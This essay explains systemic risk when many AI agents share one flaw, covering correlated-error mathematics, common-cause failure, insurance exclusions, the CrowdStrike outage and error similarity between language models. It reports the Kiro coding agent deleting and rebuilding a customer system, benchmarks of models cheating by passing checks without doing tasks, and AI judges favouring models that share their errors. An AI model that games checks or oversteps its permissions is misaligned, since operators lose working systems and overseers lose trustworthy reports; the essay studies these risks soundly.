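# When Many AI Agents Make the Same Mistake: Systemic Risk from One Flawed Decision Repeated at Scale

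## What a repeated flawed decision is, and when it becomes systemic

A repeated flawed decision is the same mistake made by many automated decision-makers because they run the same software or pursue the same badly chosen goal. Companies now use AI software to settle insurance claims, reorder stock and trade securities, often running thousands of copies on models from a few providers. Engineers, economists and computer scientists have studied such joint failures under different names. They all worry that a market or public service able to absorb many scattered mistakes can break under the same number of identical ones.

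Suppose a health insurer has a rule to refuse physiotherapy beyond the twelfth session unless the patient's file contains a code for surgery. The rule's author had knee replacements in mind and forgot stroke patients, who may need months of therapy without any operation. If such patients file 2% of claims, a clerk who follows the rule and handles 40 claims a day will wrongly refuse about four patients a week. Some of them complain, a colleague who knows more about strokes reverses the refusal, and eventually a supervisor notices that this clerk refuses far more physiotherapy than the others nearby.

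Now the insurer gives the rule to 10,000 software agents, each with the same workload, and together they wrongly refuse 8,000 patients a day. If 10,000 clerks each erred at random on 2 percent of claims, they would also make 8,000 mistakes a day, but some of those would be overpayments. A second clerk would repeat a given mistake only about one time in fifty, so a second review would catch nearly all of them. A second agent with the same rule refuses the stroke patient again. No agent stands out, because they all refuse the same share. If a quarter of the wrongly refused patients appeal and the appeals office can hear 1,000 cases a day, the backlog grows by 1,000 cases every working day, and people with unrelated appeals wait behind it.

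### Terms

Here, an agent is software that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, defines an agent more loosely, as any AI system that observes an environment and acts on it, and treats autonomy as a matter of degree. An agent's objective is the goal it pursues. Its policy is the rule, written or learned, that determines what it does in response to what it observes. For the insurer, the objective is to pay for necessary treatment and the policy is the twelve-session test. A shared flaw is a single defect in an objective, policy, model or data source that many agents have in common.

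Correlated errors are mistakes that tend to occur together across agents, so they do not cancel out when added up. In the formula for the variance of a total, they appear as an extra term for every pair of agents. Whether errors count as correlated depends on how often unrelated agents would be expected to err together. If two agents are each right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68 percent of cases (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). But suppose half the cases are so easy that both agents always get them right, and each agent is right on 60 percent of the hard half. They now agree on 76 percent of all cases, although the only link between them is the difficulty of the cases.

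*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) compared 72 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Much of the apparent excess agreement faded once the baseline allowed for question difficulty, and some of it turned slightly negative. But adjusting for difficulty can also hide correlation. OpenAI's models looked unrelated when compared only with one another, because the statistical method treated any question they all got wrong as hard. The correlation reappeared as other companies' models were added. The cause of shared errors hardly matters to an appeals office, since the patients arrive either way, but it matters a good deal for the remedy. Using another supplier's model helps if the fault lies in the model, and does little if the cases are hard for every model.

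A systemic failure is one wide enough to stop a market, supply network or public service from doing its normal work. The ECB (2009), the euro area's central bank, similarly describes systemic failure in finance as markets becoming dysfunctional, and would ideally judge its severity by the effect on the wider economy. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) also includes serious damage to social values or assets, even when the damage is slow. Under that broader definition, the insurer's refusals might be systemic even without a backlog. The rest of this discussion uses the narrower definition, under which whether the refusals are systemic depends largely on spare capacity. An appeals office able to hear 3,000 cases a day would cope, so the shared flaw would still be unjust to stroke patients but would not cause a systemic failure.

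### Four neighbouring problems

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025 is a useful example of an isolated error, partly because its cause is in dispute. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report that engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers use. According to that report, Kiro chose to delete the environment and rebuild it, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon denies that AI was at fault. It blames "misconfigured access controls" and says the outage affected only one cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon says the claim that this one affected AWS is entirely false, and GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*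 reports that a spokesperson placed the event elsewhere in the company.

The two accounts of the December incident differ less than their tone suggests, since both are consistent with an engineer having overly broad permissions and an agent using them. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which is sensible under either account. The dispute is about one change to one system. The incident would be relevant to shared flaws if copies of Kiro at hundreds of companies had encountered the same fault in the same week and deleted hundreds of environments.

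Contagion is failure that spreads from one party to the next through links between them. De Bandt and Hartmann (2000), in *Systemic Risk*, a survey of the financial literature, reserve the "narrow" sense of a systemic event for this domino effect. Their "broad" sense also includes cases in which one wide shock hits many institutions at once. Reid and colleagues give invented examples that show the same difference among AI agents. In one, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units", so a purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. This is contagion, and catching the forecasting error early would stop it. In their fraud-detection example, five agents built on one base model all miss the same scheme, and the system reports high confidence because all five agree. In this case,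 there is no first error whose correction would prevent the others. Real events often mix the two, and De Bandt and Hartmann complain that many tests for contagion between banks do not control for economic conditions that could have made all the banks fail anyway.

Deliberate collusion, unlike a shared flaw, requires an intention to gain at someone else's expense. A shared flaw may well harm the companies running the agents. The distinction is less clear in pricing because, as Jo and colleagues note, firms that independently adopt similar pricing algorithms may keep prices high without meaning to. It seems reasonable to treat that as a shared-policy problem and to leave cartels that happen to use software to competition law.

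Herding is harder to separate because it can look identical from outside. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) define an investor as herding if she would have bought on her own judgement but holds back after seeing others hold back, or the reverse. In their worked example, investors decide in turn whether to buy an asset that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each investor has a private hint that is right somewhat more often than not, and can see what earlier investors did but not the hints they had.

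Angela goes first and follows her hint. Bob follows his if it agrees with what Angela did, and otherwise tosses a coin. If both buy, Claire should buy even if her own hint is bad, because Angela's purchase offsets that hint and Bob's is further evidence for buying. Everyone after Claire is in the same position, so everyone buys and no later hint becomes public. When hints are right 55 percent of the time, the crowd settles on the wrong choice with probability 0.434, only slightly less than the 0.45 for a single investor acting alone.

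Agents with a shared flaw can make the same mistake without observing one another. This is closer to what Bikhchandani and Sharma call "spurious herding", in which people with similar problems and similar information act alike. They regard this as efficient, which is reasonable when the shared information is sound, such as news of a rise in interest rates. When agents share a flaw, however, their common interpretation is wrong. Researchers can rarely tell from trading records whether traders copied one another or responded separately to the same information, a limitation that the New York Fed (2015) also stressed. They can test software agents more directly by running them with no view of each other's actions. If the agents still make the same mistake, the cause is something they share.

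### Where the flaw sits

A shared flaw may lie in the agents' goal, in how they measure it, or in how many of them follow the same policy.

An objective flaw is a wrong goal. An insurer that instructs its agents to pay out as little as possible will get wrongful refusals even if the software works perfectly. A measurement flaw is a poor measure of a sound goal. The twelve-session rule has this flaw, because the insurer wanted to pay for necessary treatment but used a surgery code to judge whether treatment was necessary. Reid and colleagues warn that an agent optimising hard for a poor metric can follow its instructions to the letter without producing what the organisation wanted.

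With a crowding flaw, the policy is right for any one agent and does harm only when all of them follow it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can happen even with a tool that is better than the one it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that goes second gets the algorithm's second choice. An equally accurate but independent ranking would give that firm a better hire on average, because the model assumes that when two such rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top pick of either is on average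 better than its runner-up.

The proof varies the algorithm's accuracy. When a firm's rival uses the algorithm, the firm does better with its own human evaluator if the algorithm is only as accurate as a human, and better with the algorithm if it is nearly perfect. At some accuracy in between, the firm does equally well either way, so returning to its human evaluator would not hurt it. If the rival then returned to its own evaluator too, the firm would gain, because a less accurate rival choosing first leaves better candidates behind. The same holds for the rival. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people if neither used it.

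The word "flawed" fits this case only loosely. An audit of either firm's algorithm would find no defect, since the harm comes from two firms using the same good policy. As Reid and colleagues write, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." The label is still useful if it isn't read as blaming whoever built the software. The theorem also doesn't show that the harm is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proved a tight limit on the welfare loss in one kind of hiring market and concluded that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk, but it left the question open for other models.

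### Where the idea comes from

Reliability engineers met the problem in nuclear plants, which rely on redundant (spare) pumps and generators to take over when one fails. WASH-1400, an October 1975 US study of reactor accidents, warned that a common property, process, environment or outside event could disable the spares together. The modern term is common-cause failure, which NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (a 2018 guide from the US nuclear regulator) describes as several redundant components failing from one shared cause within the period when the plant needs them.

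If ten pumps each fail one time in a hundred, independently, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10²⁰. If one in a hundred of those failures has a cause that disables every pump, the chance rises to about 1 in 10,000. The regulator also does not accept a successful test of the remaining pumps as evidence that the failed one was a special case. The same caution applies when one AI agent fails and its copies have so far behaved well.

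Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, applied similar reasoning to software. Microsoft Windows then made up 94 percent of consumer client software sold in the United States, so most machines had the same weak points, and spare machines were no protection against an attack that could reach them all. They recommended using a variety of software, much as farmers plant more than one crop. Their main examples were worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, which spread so far because the machines shared a weakness. Their argument therefore does not separate the effects of a shared flaw from those of contagion.

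Kleinberg and Raghavan used the farming analogy to describe what they call algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Earlier warnings had mostly concerned a sudden shock, such as a blight or a worm, but their hiring model showed that monoculture can do damage without such a shock. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the work that followed, including a 2022 measure of how consistently systems built from shared components reject the same people. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents using the same language model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent ones. Using models from different companies may help less than expected, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

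Trading, supply chains and claims processing are useful examples because a shared error reaches people by a different route in each. Trading agents move the prices they react to. Ordering agents pass a misreading of demand up a chain of suppliers, with delays at every step. Claims agents' wrong refusals accumulate without any such feedback.

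## Why adding more agents does not average a shared error away

Suppose 10,000 ordering agents each estimate next week's demand for a product, and a typical estimate is off by 20 units in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, the average estimate will typically be off by only 0.2 units, because the overestimates and underestimates cancel. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average will typically be off by about 11 units, and adding another 10,000 agents will barely reduce that error.

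### How much error survives averaging

These figures come from the formula for the variance of an average. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation, which is the "typical" error in the example. Let each of N agents make an error with mean zero and variance s², and let r be the average correlation between pairs of agents' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

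To find the variance of the total, add up the errors and square the sum. The square contains N terms in which an agent's error multiplies itself, and these average s². It also contains N(N − 1) terms in which one agent's error multiplies another's, and these average r·s². Dividing the total by N to get the average means dividing its variance by N²:

Variance of the average = [N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s²] / N² = (1 − r)·s²/N + r·s²

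The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows. The second does not contain N, so adding agents does not reduce it. In the demand example, the first term is 0.028 and the second is 120. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) call the second term a floor. For a set of language models making trading decisions, they put it at about half of a single model's variance.

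The same formula gives the effective number of decision-makers, meaning how many fully independent agents would produce as much variability as the actual, correlated ones. An average of n independent errors has variance s²/n. Setting that equal to the variance above and solving for n gives:

Effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)·r)

For 10,000 agents with a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 10,000 divided by 3,000.7, or about 3.3. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/r.

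| Correlation | 10 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

A correlation of 0.01 between any two agents would be very hard to detect, yet it reduces 10,000 agents to the equivalent of 99 independent ones. This measure, the effective number of independent agents, originated in survey statistics. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) uses it to estimate that investors advised by consumer AI behave like about 2.0 independent investors.

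The effective number describes only variability. The derivation applies only to errors that average zero, but the errors from the health insurer's twelve-session rule always go against the patient. Averaging leaves this constant bias unchanged, however correlated the errors are. The daily number of wrongful refusals hardly changes, so an insurer that watched only for unusual swings would not detect them.

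### When correlation makes the expected damage worse

Suppose each of 10,000 agents has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake on any given day. If the mistakes are independent, the company can expect 100 a day with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so nearly every day will have between 70 and 130 mistakes. If the agents share all their mistakes, 99 days in 100 will have none, and on the remaining day all 10,000 agents will make a mistake at once.

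The mean is 100 mistakes a day in both cases. If each mistake costs $50 to fix, the company pays an average of $5,000 a day either way, but correlation changes how much the bill varies from day to day.

Suppose instead that damage is proportional to the square of the number of mistakes, so twice as many mistakes do four times the harm. The expected value of a square is the mean squared plus the variance. With independent mistakes, that is 100² + 99, or 10,099. With fully shared mistakes, it is 1 percent of 10,000², or 1,000,000, which is about 99 times as much. A correlation of 0.3 gives about 30 times the expected damage of independent mistakes.

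The square is only a convenient example, and limited capacity has a similar effect. Independent mistakes would practically never overload a correction desk that can handle 200 a day, since 200 is ten standard deviations above the average. Fully shared mistakes would overload it one day in 100, leaving 9,800 unhandled.

Correlation between agents' errors raises expected harm only when harm grows faster than the number of errors, and lowers it when harm levels off as errors accumulate. For example, one leak of a trade secret may do as much damage as 10,000 leaks. If 10,000 agents each have a 1 percent chance per day of leaking the secret, and their errors are independent, at least one will almost certainly leak it on the first day. If they always fail together, the secret will probably stay safe for months.

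All these comparisons hold each agent's error rate fixed, which can be unfair to shared software, since a company may have adopted it because it makes fewer mistakes. Where the damage from each mistake just adds to the total, any improvement in accuracy is worth having. Under the squared rule, agents that all make the same mistakes would have to err only about once in 9,900 days, instead of once in 100, to do no more expected damage than the independent ones.

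*The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026), a Cambridge student's prize essay, simulates this trade-off for a company of 200 employees who defer to the same AI. Average errors fell by 38 percent, while worst-case quarterly losses rose by 56 percent. The simulation assumes that a crisis occurs in 8 percent of quarters and that the AI is least reliable just as an outside shock arrives. It therefore illustrates how average errors can fall while worst-case losses rise, but it can't be used to estimate how likely this is at a real company.

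### Why the correlation between pairs is not enough

Expected squared damage depends only on the mean and the pairwise correlation, but most real damage depends on more than that. Two populations of 10,000 agents could therefore suffer different damage even if each has an error rate of 1 percent and a correlation of 0.3 between any two agents.

In the first population, the agents all share one outcome on 30 percent of days and act independently on the others. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) uses this mechanism to model agents voting on an answer. All 10,000 agents in the first population err together on 0.3 percent of days, or about once a year. In the second population, agents err only on bad days, which come about once a month, and each agent then has a 31 percent chance of erring. A bad day brings roughly 3,100 errors, and all 10,000 agents practically never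 err together.

A market that can absorb 5,000 mistaken orders would fail about once a year with the first population and never with the second. If it could absorb only 2,000, it would still fail about once a year with the first, but about once a month with the second. Someone who knew only the error rate and the correlation could not tell which population they had.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that for three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all of them fail at once. Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 models got 17 of the problems wrong (5.2 percent), whereas a standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. Some of the 17 could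 also be due to faults in the answer key or the automatic grading, which would make every model look wrong.

Still, the joint failure rate is the figure that matters to a company that hopes using different models will protect it from errors. If every model has the wrong answer, neither a vote among them nor a rule for choosing which one to trust can produce the right one. Across all the problems tested, the best possible scheme of either kind would score 94.8 percent.

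Engineers deal with this by modelling the common cause directly. In the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each component's failures comes from events that disable the whole group, and the remaining failures are independent. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits the model to Fleming and reports that it is still the default in safety standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. The ten pumps in the earlier nuclear example had a β of 0.01.

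When the model is applied to AI agents, redundancy soon stops helping. Suppose an insurer has agents check refusals, each agent misses 1 percent of the wrongful ones, and β is 10 percent. Adding a second agent cuts the miss rate to about 0.11 percent, because both must now miss the same case. A third cuts it to about 0.10 percent, and adding more can't lower it further, because the shared misses alone come to 10 percent of 1 percent. The insurer would do better to reduce the shared misses, perhaps by giving one reviewer different information or by using a person.

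For pumps, engineers can estimate β from experience and expert checklists. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) treated it as unknown for AI agents and tried values from zero to one. They had three models read official web pages listing the hazards of nine chemicals, and kept each hazard that a majority reported. On chemicals with several hazards, the best model made no mistakes in 70 runs, the middle one failed in 7 of 69 and the weakest in 30 of 70. They estimated a failure rate of 3.6 to 6.2 percent for the majority vote and 0.05 to 3.6 percent for the best model alone.

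Moving from no shared cause to the maximum raised the upper estimate for the vote only from 6.2 to 7.2 percent. The best model rarely failed, so it had few failures to share, and the larger risk was that the two weaker models would outvote it. Nine chemicals are too few to settle whether voting was worse, but the result suggests that adding poorer models for variety can do harm.

The beta-factor model also assumes that a common cause disables every component, as in the first population above. Other models let a shock hit each component with some probability, as in the second population. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compared several such models, set to the same pairwise dependence, for systems of 30 components. In its most stressed scenario, the average number of components that failed in the first batch ranged from about 2 to 15 across these models. Choosing between them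 requires some knowledge of what the agents share and how it fails.

### What insurers can and cannot pool

Insurance is a practical test of this mathematics because insurers rely on the term that shrinks as N grows. If 10,000 companies each have a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million through an agent's mistake, their insurer can expect to pay out $100 million a year, which equals a premium of $10,000 per company. If the losses are independent, $130 million will cover claims in nearly every year.

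Now suppose all 10,000 companies build their agents on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model made by one provider, and one defect in it causes all the losses. The insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Its expected payout is the same, because expected losses add up whether or not they happen together. But to survive, it would need a hundred years of premiums in reserve when the defect appeared.

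Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers can't afford a provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses", according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They concluded that the concentration of customers on a few foundation models is the clearest new problem for insurers, while many other AI losses resemble risks that insurers already know. They worked from insurers' public statements, which may differ from what the contracts would pay.

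Insurers began asking to exclude AI losses around the time of Kalinich's remark. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had filed requests with US regulators. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* reproduces Berkley's wording, which bars claims arising from "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone, so on its face an allegation would be enough. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026.

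Many American insurers use standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026 it has offered three optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes them using Verisk's summary. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising out of generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work.

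The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big I, a US association of insurance agents. An agent built on a language model would seem to fit that definition, but the twelve-session rule would not, because nobody trained it on data. Verisk was considering additional exclusions that would cover AI agents by name, a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal in an October 2026 story that Hindustan Times carried as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

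The standard forms probably matter less than the headlines suggest for bad trades and mistaken orders, which mostly cost money without injuring anyone or damaging property. These losses are more likely to lead to claims on professional liability policies, where insurers have written their own exclusions. National Law Review quotes one from Hamilton Select that applies to any claim "in any way involving" the insured's alleged use of generative AI.

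It is unclear how many policies now contain an AI exclusion. CSIS cites an April 2026 news report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of requests. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* cites an approval rate of just over 41 percent, with under 1 percent refused, which would leave most requests undecided or withdrawn. Approval only gives an insurer the option to use an exclusion. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own, and a spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company adopts the standard forms automatically.

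Brokers are also resisting AI exclusions. Marsh, the largest, told insurers in October 2026 that if they imposed such exclusions, it would advise clients to seek cover elsewhere. *When AI Goes Rogue*, a December 2026 analysis by the law firm Stewarts, reports that cyber insurers have not yet widely adopted exclusions that would stop a victim of a rogue agent from claiming. The firm considers cover less certain for the company that operated the agent.

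Some insurers sell AI cover. Munich Re's aiSure, available since 2018, pays out when a model's measured performance falls below an agreed level, and the company offers up to $50 million of cover for model errors. CSIS also lists Armilla, which covers up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which covers up to $50 million and requires certification with quarterly outside testing. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026.

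These limits cap only what an insurer pays each customer, so its total loss can still be large if many customers claim together. Full claims on 400 policies of $25 million each would be enough to produce the $10 billion loss in the example. To control its total exposure, an insurer would also have to limit how many of its customers depend on the same model, which is difficult at present because insurers often don't know which models their customers use.

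That lack of information and the shortage of past claims for setting a price are both reasons to exclude AI, even without any correlation. The losses that CSIS describes, from a C$812 chatbot case against Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, arose in separate disputes. The exclusions are therefore weak evidence that shared errors are already causing large losses. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports that analysts at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter argued in 2025 that AI was not yet a single point of failure. They said that two leading firms that model cyber catastrophes agreed, because AI was not yet widespread enough or important enough to companies' revenue. But the analysts were mainly concerned with cyberattacks and outages, and such models might entirely miss an agent that keeps running while making bad decisions.

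If losses did become too concentrated for private insurers, governments could cover the top layer, as the United States does for nuclear accidents and terrorism. CSIS recommends preparing such a scheme for AI, but recognises that it would be harder to design. A reactor accident happens at one known site, whereas a defect in a foundation model could cause losses at thousands of companies, and someone would have to establish that those losses shared a cause before the government paid.

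## How separate agents come to share the same flaw

An insurer or government trying to show that thousands of losses had one cause would need to know what the agents had in common. They may run the same code or use the same foundation model. Different models may have learned from similar data. Agents may also pursue the same target, read the same live data or follow the same regulation. Companies need to know which of these caused the losses, because replacing the model won't help if the fault is in a price feed.

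The basic test is to replay the cases that went wrong, changing one shared ingredient and keeping everything else fixed. If the mistake disappears, that ingredient contributed to it.

| What the agents share | What to change in the replay |
|---|---|
| Code or an update | Restore the previous version |
| A foundation model | Use another provider's model with the same instructions, tools and data |
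| Training data | Try several providers' models, then a person or software that did not learn from the same material |
| An objective or success measure | Keep the model and reward a different result |
| A live data feed | Supply corrected data |
| A regulation or industry standard | Lift the requirement in a trial, or look at firms it does not cover |

### One faulty update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its Falcon sensor, a program that watches for attacks. The file affected about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). CrowdStrike traced the crash to a single field in that file, which makes the shared flaw unusually easy to identify, although the sensor was not an AI agent of the kind that settles claims.

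CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) dates the underlying fault to February, when a new version of the sensor introduced a template for detecting misuse of the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. The template's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the tests and the early files all had a wildcard in the 21st field, which accepts any value, so the sensor never looked for that input. The July file required a specific value there, so the sensor tried to read an entry that did not exist, accessed invalid memory and crashed Windows.

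The program CrowdStrike used to check such files before release also assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company also relied on a stress test in March and on four earlier additions that had worked on customers' machines. None of these had used the 21st field, so their success was no evidence that a file using it would work.

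The pattern of crashes points clearly to the update. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Windows machines that were offline for those 78 minutes did not crash, and neither did Macs, Linux machines or computers with a sensor older than February's. In a replay, restoring the older version of either the July file or the February code would prevent the crash, so both were causes, and the company repaired both.

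Withdrawing the file did little for machines already crashing, because many could not stay online long enough to download the correction, as CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* acknowledged. Technicians had to start each machine in safe mode, delete the file and restart, according to The Record's *IT teams scramble to recover from CrowdStrike incident*. If Microsoft's BitLocker had encrypted the drive, they also needed a recovery key. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that the outage itself prevented some organisations from getting their keys. It took until 29 July for about 99 percent of the Windows sensors to come back online.

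Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike outage affected less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, and attributed the wide disruption to the critical services that CrowdStrike's customers run. IT Brew's *How did CrowdStrike’s outage impact IT teams?* (2025) cites an estimate by the insurer Parametrix that the outage hit about a quarter of Fortune 500 companies and cost them $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. A flaw can therefore do more damage than the share of machines affected would suggest.

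CrowdStrike now checks the number of inputs when it builds the sensor, stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and tests every field with specific values. Before the July file, it already released new sensor software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and let customers stay up to two versions behind. The July file bypassed these safeguards because the company treated it as configuration data, not code. CrowdStrike now releases such files in stages too. By July 2025, according to the company's *One Year Later* (2025), customers could schedule these files or lock a machine to one version, and a sensor stuck in a crash loop could automatically switch the machine to safe mode.

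Companies could easily make the same distinction between code and data with AI agents. A company might test a new model for weeks before giving it to 10,000 agents, yet send a revised price list or policy document to all of them at once.

### One foundation model

Agents built on the same foundation model start with the same tendencies, even if the companies that build them have no other connection. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. One measures how often a model cheats, for example by passing an automatic check without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent of cases, and xAI's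 Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent.

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, said that a company running an open model on its own machines wants to know that the model behaves reasonably by default. Few such companies can retrain it. Even low rates of cheating matter at scale, because agents get many chances to cheat each day, as Gray Swan points out in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If 10,000 agents each had ten chances a day, a cheating rate of 0.8 percent would mean 800 cases daily, and a rate of 4.1 percent would mean 4,100.

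However, these averages do not show whether copies of a model would cheat together. Gray Swan's cheating benchmark covers 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would average 4 percent, and so would a model that cheated at random in 4 percent of runs of every scenario.

The rates also vary with the test. On CheatBench, a rival benchmark run by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11 percent and Grok's was 78 percent, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The next lowest was Muse Spark 1.3, at 39 percent. In Gray Swan's results, OpenAI's models had the four lowest rates. The two benchmarks use different tasks and may have tested different model versions, so some disagreement is unsurprising. A company that adopts a model seems to inherit a tendency to cheat that varies with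 the task, so it would have to measure the rate on its own work.

### Different models that learned alike

Changing provider helps only if the new model lacks the old one's flaw. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a second dataset, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the agreement was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

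Sharing a developer raised this agreement by about 2 percentage points in the smaller group of models and 7 in the larger. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers controlled for developer and, in the larger group, architecture and size. Some pairs were unexpectedly close. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9 percent of the cases where both erred, so a customer who bought both for variety would have gained very little. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

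Comparison with random choice overstates how much the agents' errors agree, though, because it ignores question difficulty, which accounted for much of the apparent excess in Jo and colleagues' comparison. The measure is also uninformative for decisions with only two outcomes. If two claims agents can only pay or refuse, and both get the same claim wrong, they have necessarily made the same mistake. For these agents, the useful measure is how often both get the same claim wrong.

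Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Careful recruiters at all 20 firms would presumably also have rejected some of these applicants as unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were mistakes.

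Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied whether errors become more alike as models improve. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Their measure takes the agreement they observed, subtracts what two independent models of the same accuracy would show, and divides by the most that the difference could be:

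Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80 percent of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 64 percent and both would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3 percent, so they would be expected to agree on 65.3 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, their similarity is the agreement above that expected level, 0.147, divided by the most it could be, 0.347, or about 0.42. The full measure works the same way but uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

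Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend. Ross and colleagues examine the same link between capability and correlation in trading.

Models that share errors are also less able to check each other's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers without an answer key, and the judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41 percent and Llama 51 percent on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

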